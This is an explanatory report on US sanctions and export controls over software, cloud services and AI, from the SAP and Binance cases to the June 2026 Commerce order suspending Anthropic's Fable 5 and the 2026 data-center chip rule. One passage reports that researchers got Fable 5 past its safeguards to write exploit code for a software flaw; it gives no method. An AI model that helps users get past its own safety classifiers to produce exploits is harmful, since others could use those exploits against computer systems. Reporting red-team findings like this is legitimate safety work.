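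SAP was warned repeatedly. An internal audit in 2006 found that it could not tell which country a download was going to and recommended that it start checking. Further audits raised the problem in 2007, 2010 and 2014, and the executive board heard about it in 2010. The American company that delivered the downloads could already screen IP addresses by location, but SAP did not start using this screening until 2015. Some resellers advertised their Iranian connections on their websites. From 2011, whistleblowers told SAP that it was selling to Iranian front companies, but SAP did not properly investigate and confirm the claims until later.

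The second route was through several American cloud businesses that SAP acquired from 2011, which sold software that customers used over the internet. SAP's own checks found that most had no full sanctions program and some had no sanctions controls at all. SAP let them remain standalone companies and left a small American team to bring them into compliance, though some of the businesses saw no need for sanctions checks. Two of them sold subscriptions to customers outside Iran, which then gave access to people inside the country. SAP did not fix the problem until September 2017.

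OFAC counted 190 apparent violations worth $3.7 million, of which only eight were cloud sales. A legal analysis on JD Supra reports more than 20,000 releases of software to users in Iran, and about 2,360 people there who used the cloud services. A provider that checks only the company signing the contract would have seen eight cloud customers outside Iran but not the users inside it.

SAP paid more than $8 million to settle with three agencies, including OFAC's penalty of $2.13 million. It avoided prosecution, and a senior Justice Department official said the penalties would have been far worse if it had not come forward. SAP blocked downloads from embargoed countries, dismissed five employees and had an outside auditor review resellers' proposed sales. It also required newly acquired companies to block users by location, and agreed to send BIS annual audits for three years.

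OFAC accused both SAP and Microsoft of reckless disregard for sanctions, but raised SAP's penalty 62 percent above the starting figure and cut Microsoft's by half. The most likely reason is that SAP's board had known of the weakness for years, whereas OFAC found no evidence that Microsoft's American managers knew about the sales.

### Binance: users moved past the checks

Binance is an exchange where people trade cryptocurrencies. Its software matched buyers and sellers by price and time, regardless of where they were. Whenever it matched an American with someone in Iran, it caused the American to break US sanctions. To prevent this, Binance had to remove either its American users or its users in sanctioned countries. In 2018 it announced policies against serving sanctioned countries, but it kept many users from both groups for years.

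OFAC (2023) based much of its case against Binance on internal messages. One compliance manager wrote that the chief executive wanted compliance staff to make Binance "APPEAR compliant". In 2019, while preparing a separate exchange for Americans, the company discussed blocking them from the main one. The chief executive wanted a notice that would hint that Americans could use a virtual private network (VPN) "without explicitly stating it". A VPN routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the website receives that server's IP address instead of the user's. Binance also let people keep trading from IP addresses in sanctioned countries if they had submitted identity documents from elsewhere.

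OFAC counted 1,667,153 sanctions violations by Binance between 2017 and 2022, worth $706 million. They made up less than 0.0028 percent of Binance's trading and earned it perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. Binance paid $968.6 million to settle, thousands of times what it had earned, although a payment to the Justice Department covered most of that sum. The Treasury's financial-crimes bureau reached a separate $3.4 billion settlement with the company (U.S. Treasury, 2023). Binance agreed to verify every user's identity, rescreened all active users and accepted an outside monitor for five years.

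| Company | Value at issue | Maximum penalty | OFAC settlement | Ratio of settlement to value | Reported itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $269,000 | $1.04 billion | $134,523 | 0.5 | Yes |
| SAP | $3.7 million | $56 million | $2.1 million | 0.6 | Yes |
| Microsoft | $12.1 million | $405 million | $3.0 million | 0.2 | Yes |
| Binance | $706 million | $592 billion | $968.6 million | 1.4 | No |

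The penalty may well have cost Microsoft less than the investigation did. OFAC's fines alone pose little threat to a large provider with weak screening if it isn't trying to evade the rules and reports its own mistakes.

### What each check caught and missed

| Check | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Downloads in Iran (SAP); logins from sanctioned places (Binance) | VPN users; blocked companies in places that were not embargoed |
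| Payment data | Nothing that OFAC reported in these cases | Customers who paid a reseller |
| Registration and identity documents | Users who declared that they were in a sanctioned country (Binance) | Front companies; people with papers from another country |
| Reseller reports | Some of Microsoft's final customers | Customers whom resellers left out or described wrongly |

An IP address indicates where a connection comes from but not who is using it. Checking IP addresses could have flagged a Microsoft customer in Crimea, which was under embargo, but a blocked company in Moscow would have looked like any other Russian customer, since Americans could still sell software to most of Russia at the time. The check also fails if a middleman in Dubai downloads the software and sends it on to Tehran by other means.

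Identity papers don't show where a person is. An Iranian living in Tehran can pass a document check with a Turkish passport, so Binance's policy of trusting papers over IP addresses was very useful to such users. Company documents can also mislead. The front companies in SAP's case were registered in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Malaysia, so a seller checking their paperwork would have had no reason to refuse them.

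Payment data helps identify customers only if they pay the provider directly. Microsoft Ireland invoiced resellers, so the payments identified resellers. Payment data can also lead providers to cut off the wrong people. When online services left Russia in 2024, several closed the account of anyone who had ever paid with a Russian bank card, according to The Bell's *New US sanctions hit mid-tier online providers*. That would include Russians who had emigrated.

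Resellers know the customer best, but they lose a sale if they report a problem. Microsoft relied on resellers for customers' names, which it could have demanded as a condition of supply. SAP could have learned about some of its resellers by reading their websites.

In all four cases the company already held much of the evidence. Microsoft had tax numbers, Binance had phone numbers, and SAP's IP data later confirmed the Iranian downloads. If each company had combined its own records, it would have prevented many of the violations. This would have been less effective against a customer with a VPN, a foreign bank card and a clean shell company. None of the four settlements describes a customer that careful, perhaps because they are hard to detect.

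### The 2024 ban on business software for Russia

On June 12, 2024, the Treasury issued OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024), which took effect on September 12. It bars Americans, and anyone supplying from the United States, from providing two kinds of service to any person in Russia. One is IT consultancy and design, such as planning a company's computer systems or writing custom software. The other is technical support and cloud-based services for two families of software:

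- **Enterprise management software**, which runs a company's accounts, supply chain, customer records or projects.
- **Design and manufacturing software**, such as the programs engineers use to draw buildings and machine parts.

An American firm therefore may not sell a Russian company an online accounting system or send it a patch for its design software. It may sell an online system for health records, because that is not on the list. Free web applications such as email and spreadsheets remain legal, as does internet access. OFAC (2024) lists VPN services for customers in Russia as permitted. The policy was to keep ordinary Russians connected to the outside world, but an IP check cannot reliably locate a customer who uses a VPN.

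The ban has three exclusions. The first covers services to any company in Russia that an American owns or controls, so a US multinational could keep its Russian subsidiary on the group's accounting system. The Iran rule, by contrast, restricts American-owned subsidiaries. The second covers services for winding down or selling a foreign-owned business in Russia. The third covers software that the Commerce Department allows, or would allow, to go to Russia. According to OFAC's *What is covered by the exclusions under 3(i) and 3(ii)* (2024), this exclusion protects certain civilian businesses in Russia that are wholly owned subsidiaries, branches or joint ventures of companies based in the United States or in listed partner countries.

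For buyers, location matters far more than ownership. OFAC says an American firm may supply building-design software over the cloud to a Russian company's subsidiary in a third country, if the subsidiary has an office and staff there and does not pass the software to its parent. If the parent's employees in Russia use it, the supply is illegal, because OFAC treats a service as going to Russia when someone there ultimately benefits from it. The American firm therefore has to know whether the subsidiary shares its passwords with people in Russia after the sale.

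### What the providers did and what changed

The European Union had already imposed a similar ban, and Microsoft began acting on it before the American ban took effect. In early 2024, Microsoft cited the European ban in a letter to Russian customers and gave March 20 as the cutoff, and reports listed more than 50 affected products, according to BleepingComputer (2024). The European rule presumably bound Microsoft through its Irish subsidiary. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services* (2024) reported that Microsoft postponed the date and then cut off companies in stages, but not individuals.

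Amazon's cloud business stopped accepting new Russian customers in 2022 but presumably kept serving existing ones, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. In 2024 it too told Russian clients it would suspend their service. Google closed its BigQuery data service in Russia and finally turned off its AdSense advertising program there around the time of the American ban, The Bell reported.

Smaller providers often went further than the law required. The Bell counted more than a dozen well-known services that left Russia, including Notion, a project-management tool, and Recraft, an AI design service. Many probably qualified for an exemption, but they could not tell whether their product counted as "enterprise management software" and left rather than risk a violation. Google and Microsoft could pay sanctions lawyers to find out what they could keep selling. The departure of the website builders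 Wix and Ecwid alone affected about 2,500 small and medium-sized businesses, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian IT sector hit by latest round of US sanctions*.

Despite this, The Bell found that hardly anybody in Russia noticed the day the ban began. According to a survey of some 80 managers reported in Tunik-Fryz's *No equivalent* (2026), more than 70 percent of Russian companies were still using foreign software. In construction, which depends on the kind of design software the ban covers, about 90 percent of workstations run foreign programs, according to ComNews' *Около 90% рабочих мест в строительной отрасли оснащены зарубежным ПО* (2026).

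These figures do not show that the ban failed, because much of the software is probably old copies that keep running without the maker's help, and some foreign suppliers are not American. The ban also leaves out some software, such as backup programs. About 70 percent of companies in key sectors still use foreign backup programs, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Still Relies on Western Backup Software* (2026).

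A software cutoff is easier to enforce when the program has to contact its maker's servers, because the maker can then refuse it. In Realnoe Vremya's *How businesses are switching to domestic software*, a builder says his company relied on AutoCAD, a drawing program, and for a time bought licenses through unofficial imports. That became much harder when AutoCAD's maker, Autodesk, moved to subscriptions that it verifies online.

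But customers can also buy an online service through someone else. Some Russian organizations had used foreign accounts to buy Microsoft subscriptions, according to BleepingComputer. Russian companies spent almost 75 billion roubles (nearly $1 billion) on foreign IT services in the second quarter of 2026, almost a third more than in the previous quarter, according to CNews' *Импортозамещение дало трещину* (2026).

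A similar trade has grown up around AI. By August 2026 about 50 unofficial sellers were offering Russian businesses access to foreign AI models, often through Chinese intermediaries, up from a handful in late 2025. They took in 100 to 150 million roubles a month, less than $2 million, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026). The estimate comes from GPTunneL, an AI tools platform with reason to complain about unofficial rivals. It estimates the official market at about 700 million roubles a month, and official sellers also get their access through foreign companies, their own or their partners'. The 2024 ban does not name AI models, so it is unclear how many of these sales break American law.

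### The exemption for information

The Treasury could not have banned everything Russians might get from American websites. IEEPA forbids the President to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly, whatever the format or medium. Congress added this limit, the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. It protects trade in books, films, news and other works even with embargoed countries.

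As in the Iran regulations, OFAC applies the exemption for information to finished works but not to services. An American publisher may therefore sell an Iranian engineer an existing book on steel frames but may not write one to order for him. An online news archive would be exempt, but a cloud program that processes a customer's own invoices would not. OFAC also generally excludes software subject to the EAR from the exemption. This is partly why the Russia ban covers consulting, support and the online delivery of named types of software. When OFAC announced that ban, it noted that the exemption still applied.

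The hard cases are services that do both, and the exemption helped defeat a ban on one of them. In 2020 the Commerce Department used IEEPA to try to stop American companies from distributing and supporting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, in *TikTok v. Trump* and *Marland v. Trump*, partly because people use the app to share videos and other informational material. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, not content, but the judges thought a ban on those transactions would probably still restrict the exchange of information indirectly, which the statute also forbids.

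An online accounting system is much easier to restrict through sanctions than TikTok, because customers buy it to process their own records. The line between the two remains largely untested in court, since providers have little reason to litigate when they can settle for a few million dollars. The exemption also limits only IEEPA powers. The EAR have no equivalent beyond excluding published material, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but one company challenging the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models has invoked the IEEPA exemption anyway.

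## Is using a hosted AI model an export?

Sanctions cover services, so OFAC could penalize SAP for cloud subscriptions that people in Iran used. The EAR mostly cover items, and someone who types a question into a model on someone else's servers gets back only an answer. From 2009, BIS told companies that such remote use was generally not an export. For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, took the opposite position on two of Anthropic's models.

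### What BIS told cloud companies

In 2008 a company that let customers run programs on its machines over the internet asked BIS whether the EAR covered its business. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The company did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, and it was not the exporter of the results they took away. Sending customers controlled software or unpublished manuals could still be an export.

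BIS added that the EAR's separate limits on Americans who knowingly help missile, chemical or biological weapons programs still apply to such services, and that OFAC may require a license too.

In January 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when its foreign IT staff in the United States can see customers' controlled files. In a passage quoted by the software industry group BSA, it reasoned that the provider "would not be making a deemed export" because it was not an exporter. Lawyers found this odd, according to Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), because a deemed export occurs when a foreigner in the United States gets access to controlled technology. BIS's reasoning also left the customer responsible for what the provider's staff could see.

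The third opinion is the closest to the case of a hosted model. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considers customers who use all of a program's features on an American server and never download it. BIS saw no export of software, since the foreign user only sends in data and gets processed data back. The company had asked in particular about encryption software that some foreign governments need a license to obtain, and under the opinion those governments could use it remotely without one. However, BIS noted that "there may be export of technology in this context".

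An AI developer that read these opinions could reasonably conclude that it does not have to check its users' citizenship. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page still listed all three in August 2026.

BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing offer less protection than they appear to, because each answers one company's question about one set of facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. In the 2009 case, customers supplied their own data and the provider could not see what they were running, whereas an AI developer supplies the model and can usually read the requests.

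### Why "release" is the disputed word

A transaction needs a license under the EAR only if it involves an item subject to the EAR, that item is exported, reexported or transferred, and a rule requires a license. A model on a server in Virginia meets the first condition, because everything in the United States is subject to the EAR. An is-informed letter can impose the license requirement, but it cannot turn an activity that is not an export into one.

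Anthropic did not send its users a copy of either model, so the argument is mostly about another kind of export, the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and this reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on either one orally or in writing. For example, a foreign visitor to a factory who reads the drawings of a machine has received a release, while one who only walks past the machine probably has not.

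According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained when it revised these definitions in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. Users of a hosted model never see its weights, architecture or source code, so on this reading no amount of use releases the model.

### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

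The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, previously the White House's AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said officials had described only one narrow technique to it, and only orally, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

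Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an is-informed letter, the tool BIS had used to stop Applied Materials from shipping certain machines to one Chinese customer. Lutnick's letter was far broader, requiring a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

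Anthropic could have applied for licenses through BIS's online portal. But the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports.

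He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways around the safeguards, and staff and computing capacity for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work. Still, Anthropic negotiated while its best models were switched off, which put the government in a strong position whether or not the order was legal.

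### The grounds that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

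Section 4817 helps the government in one respect, since it lists a notice to a single company as an example of an interim control. But the section covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

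The military-intelligence provision concerns particular users in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner on Earth. Officials had some reason to worry about a model that could find and exploit software flaws, and a Chinese intelligence officer could presumably have evaded a ban limited to China by opening an account through a friend in Toronto. Commerce had often sent is-informed letters to makers of chips and chipmaking machines, but those generally concerned specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The House members also asked why other public models with similar abilities remained unrestricted if the capability was the problem.

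Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and transfers of an item. If remote use is none of these, Anthropic could have kept its service running and complied with the letter by not sending anyone the model itself. Few companies would take that risk, because if each user counted as one violation, a thousand foreign users could mean $374 million in civil penalties at ECRA's flat maximum. BIS could also have issued a denial order.

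### What might count as the export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any use of the running model. Commerce's case differs for each.

The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export, because BIS had already listed some model weights as controlled technology. Giving a foreign engineer a copy is probably a release. The 2011 opinion does not change this, because it concerned customers' data, and the weights are Anthropic's own. So the order was probably easiest to justify legally for foreign employees who work directly with weights. Rozenshtein points out that covering them may also have been counterproductive, since some of them might be needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. This argument does not apply to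 ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

Commerce could try to cover ordinary users by arguing that using a model for long enough is equivalent to having it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so it would be awkward for the company to deny the danger.

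The EAR contain a close parallel that favors Anthropic, though. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Releasing source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but releasing object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the source. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving an answer one. Distillation also takes a great many answers, whereas the order would have covered a Canadian who asked Fable 5 one question about a recipe.

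### Answers as technology

A more promising argument for the government is that the model's answers can themselves be exports. Under the EAR, technology means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, and the list of controlled products includes some software and equipment for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote unpublished instructions for building such a tool for a reader in Shanghai, the developer would arguably have exported controlled technology. The government would not have to show that the model had been released, because the instructions plainly had been. BIS allowed for this possibility in 2014 when it said that remote use might involve an export of technology.

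The 2009 opinion was about customers who processed their own data, whereas the valuable information here comes from the provider's model. This weakens the argument a provider could make that, under the opinion, it is not the exporter of results that the customer takes away.

The argument covers only some of a model's answers, which is less than the government needed. An answer that repeats a published textbook is outside the EAR, however alarming the subject. Lutnick's letter put the license requirement on the models and did not identify the products that their answers might help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has requested yet look like the "potential access" that BIS said in 2016 was not a release.

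To justify banning all use of a model because it can give dangerous answers, Commerce would have to show that the provider's filters do not work, and the facts are in dispute. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing center consider its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Lutnick has not published the evidence for Commerce's side.

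### Published software and informational materials

The EAR exclude published software and technology, meaning anything the public can obtain and freely pass on. Almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so this exclusion is a plausible defense for Anthropic, according to Harvard Law Review. The weakness is that subscribers could use the model but could not obtain a copy to pass on. The exclusion might work better as a reply to Commerce. If selling access amounts to releasing the model, Anthropic had released it to the public, and if it does not, there was no export. For Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, only the argument that there was no export would work.

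The other exemption, for "information or informational materials", helped TikTok in 2020. It limits the President's powers under IEEPA, but Lutnick cited ECRA, so the exemption seems unlikely to decide the matter unless the government turned to sanctions powers to defend the order.

Sanctions powers cover cloud services, as in the Treasury's 2024 ban on software for Russia, but they depend on a declared emergency. An existing emergency order addresses foreign threats to American information technology, but according to the Harvard Law Review it is a poor fit because its main purpose is to control what comes into the country.

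Commerce had a reasonable argument that its power covered model weights, a respectable one that it covered particular answers, and a weak one that it covered ordinary use of the model. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The bill is modest evidence that BIS did not already have that power, since Congress sometimes writes into law powers that an agency already has.

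### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an American maker of litigation software and an Anthropic customer, took these questions to court on June 23. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked the federal district court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion says in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

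Legion faced two obstacles besides the merits. ECRA exempts most Commerce decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies. That leaves challengers with constitutional claims or the argument that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers, which courts seldom accept. The government could also argue that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to switch off the models for everyone, which the order did not strictly require.

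Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case once the challenged order is no longer in effect, though they can let it continue if the government is likely to do the same thing again. No ruling on whether the order was lawful had become public by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the case is still open. Anthropic, which had the most to lose and the best standing to sue, called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated.

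### One company, many nationalities

Most of the rules that matter to multinationals depend on who owns a company or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The June order instead depended on each user's nationality and location. Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers companies not organized under US law, so an Irish subsidiary is a foreign person even if an Ohio company owns all of it.

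The table compares the order, as Commerce read the law, with an imaginary rule that covered every company with a Chinese ultimate parent.

| User | June 12 order | Rule based on a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in the Ohio office of an American company | Not covered | Not covered |
| French citizen on a work visa in the same office | Covered | Not covered |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence in the same office | Not covered | Not covered |
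| US citizen at the company's Irish subsidiary in Dublin | Covered, because the use is abroad | Not covered |
| US citizen at a Chinese company's subsidiary in California | Not covered | Covered |
| Chinese citizen at a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Covered | Covered |

An ordinary deemed export rule treats a release to the French engineer as an export to France, and most technology can go to France without a license. But Lutnick's requirement applied to every destination, so it covered her just as it would a Russian engineer.

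The customer could apply a test like this most easily, because as the employer it has seen its workers' immigration papers. The model's provider has a corporate account and perhaps a list of email addresses, so it would have to rely on the customer to check its own staff. The customer would have to do so without breaking American laws against discrimination by citizenship or national origin.

Sorting people by login would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies about tools that call a model in the background. If American programmers in Ohio built a help-desk tool on Fable 5, for example, a support worker in Manila could use the model all day without knowing it. Some software switches automatically to a provider's newest model, so a company could be using the restricted one without having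 chosen it. The firm advised clients to find out which users, business units and countries could use the models, even indirectly, and to record when they cut off access.

Under the June 26 letter, access depended instead on whether an organization was named in the annex. If it was, its foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too. This test is much easier to administer, and it works like an Entity List in reverse, with a license needed for everyone who is not named. An approved American company's Irish subsidiary would apparently have needed its own place in the annex, because the subsidiary's workers are not the American company's own employees.

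### The control on model weights

Before June 2026, Commerce had tried to control AI models only by controlling copies of them. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS created classification 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that only a few developers could then afford. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models less capable than the best downloadable ones. It required a license to send covered weights to any other country, with exceptions that depended largely on where the recipient and its ultimate parent had their headquarters.

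BIS applied the same idea to American data centers. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, it warned cloud companies to take care when training such a model for a customer with a foreign ultimate parent, even if the customer was an American subsidiary. Otherwise, a Chinese group's California subsidiary could rent American computers, train a model and send the weights to its parent in China.

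Hardly any of this had practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Congress's auditor, the GAO, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Classification 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June. He did not cite it as a ground, and it would have been of little use to him because it covered only model weights.

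BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, in the same rule that dealt with overseas data centers. Sending a model's weights abroad, which can't be undone, now appears to be less restricted than asking a model a question was in June. For 18 days that month, a Canadian needed the US government's permission to ask Fable 5 a question. A developer could now apparently send the complete weights of an unpublished American model to a company in Canada without a license, unless BIS has privately told it that it needs one.

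Mayer Brown suggests a compromise based on 0Y521, the EAR's holding category for items that BIS wants to control before it has worked out a permanent classification. Under 0Y521, BIS could publish the technical features that make a model worrying, so that every developer would know in advance whether its model was covered.

### After the withdrawal

Commerce is not known to have sent any other developer a letter like the one Anthropic received, though such letters are private and more may exist. It has also influenced releases in other ways. On June 26, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI did so at the government's request, and no export order has been made public.

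In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. After Commerce's June letter, a developer has good reason to agree to delay a release, since Commerce could send another letter once the model is out. Such agreements also make a court ruling less likely, because a company that holds back its own model has no order to challenge.

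## Can Chinese-owned companies rent AI chips abroad?

Chinese-owned companies can rent AI chips abroad, but since November 19, 2026, supplying the chips to a data center outside the United States has required a license if the data center rents these companies more than a modest amount of computing power. Before then, it usually didn't require one. Commerce had to stretch the EAR to treat a question typed into a hosted model as an export. Rented computing is easier to regulate because someone has to ship the chips to the data center first. The new rule sets conditions on the chips and does not directly overturn BIS's old opinion that selling computing time is not an export.

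### Renting what they could not buy

Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is (BIS, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a license (Liu, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026). But a Malaysian or Indonesian company with no Chinese parent could buy them without one and rent them to the Chinese firm over the internet.

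INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, used this route. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers for about $100 million, with INF Tech lined up as the customer. The racks held about 2,300 Blackwell chips, which nobody could sell to a Chinese company without a license. INF Tech's engineers could use them from Shanghai while the chips stayed in Jakarta, and apparently none of the companies involved needed a license.

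*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times analysis, which found that companies with Chinese customers or some Chinese ownership had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The customers included Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American banks, hedge funds and public pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in companies with Chinese ties that build, supply or run data centers in the region. That figure counts investment in whole companies, so it doesn't measure how much computing Chinese firms rent.

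Megaspeed, the Singapore chip buyer that BIS put on the Entity List in November, may have operated on a similar scale alone. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Sending them there without a license would have been smuggling, which was already illegal, whereas renting them out from Malaysia was generally legal.

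### What now needs a license

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. It applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, knowing that they will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data center can be in any foreign country. BIS decides license applications case by case, so a license is possible but not guaranteed.

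Both direct and indirect access count. For example, a Malaysian data center might rent 2,000 chips to a Singapore cloud company with no Chinese owners, which rents half of them to a developer in Shanghai. The Shanghai developer then has indirect access, so whoever supplies the chips needs a license if they know about the arrangement.

"Knowledge" has its usual EAR meaning, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. A server maker would find it hard to claim it didn't know who would use the servers if the data center's investors had a presentation naming ByteDance as the main tenant. If the tenant is a newly formed company with a mailbox address and a very large order, the seller has reason to ask more questions. BIS expects exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers.

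The exporter's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. If a data center takes on a Chinese customer a year later, the duty falls on the data center's owner or operator, or on whoever makes the transfer, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. A Thai operator that switches 1,000 chips from a local bank to a Chinese AI developer may therefore need an American license, although the chips have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator was not a party to the original export.

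The de minimis rule provides no exemption either. Morrison Foerster describes the new control as a "see-through" provision, under which American chips remain covered after a foreign manufacturer builds them into another product. Without this provision, a foreign-made system with American AI chips worth a fifth of its price would have been exempt in most countries. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, and the foreign direct product rule already covers those.

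### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

BIS sets the threshold at more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. If a chip can work with several lengths, the EAR use the one that gives the highest result.

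Nvidia's H100, for example, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1. 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip.
2. 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips.

So a data center can provide 757 H100s to a Chinese company without crossing the line, and the 758th crosses it. The same calculation for other chips gives:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to cross the line |
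|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,614 | 8 | 20,912 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |

The speeds come from the manufacturers' ratings. Advertised speeds are often twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip calculations with zeros, a shortcut the EAR do not count.

Nvidia also sells racks of 72 slightly faster Blackwell chips, each rated at about 40,000 TPP. One rack totals about 2.9 million TPP, so it takes five to exceed the limit. The 32 racks in Jakarta total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit.

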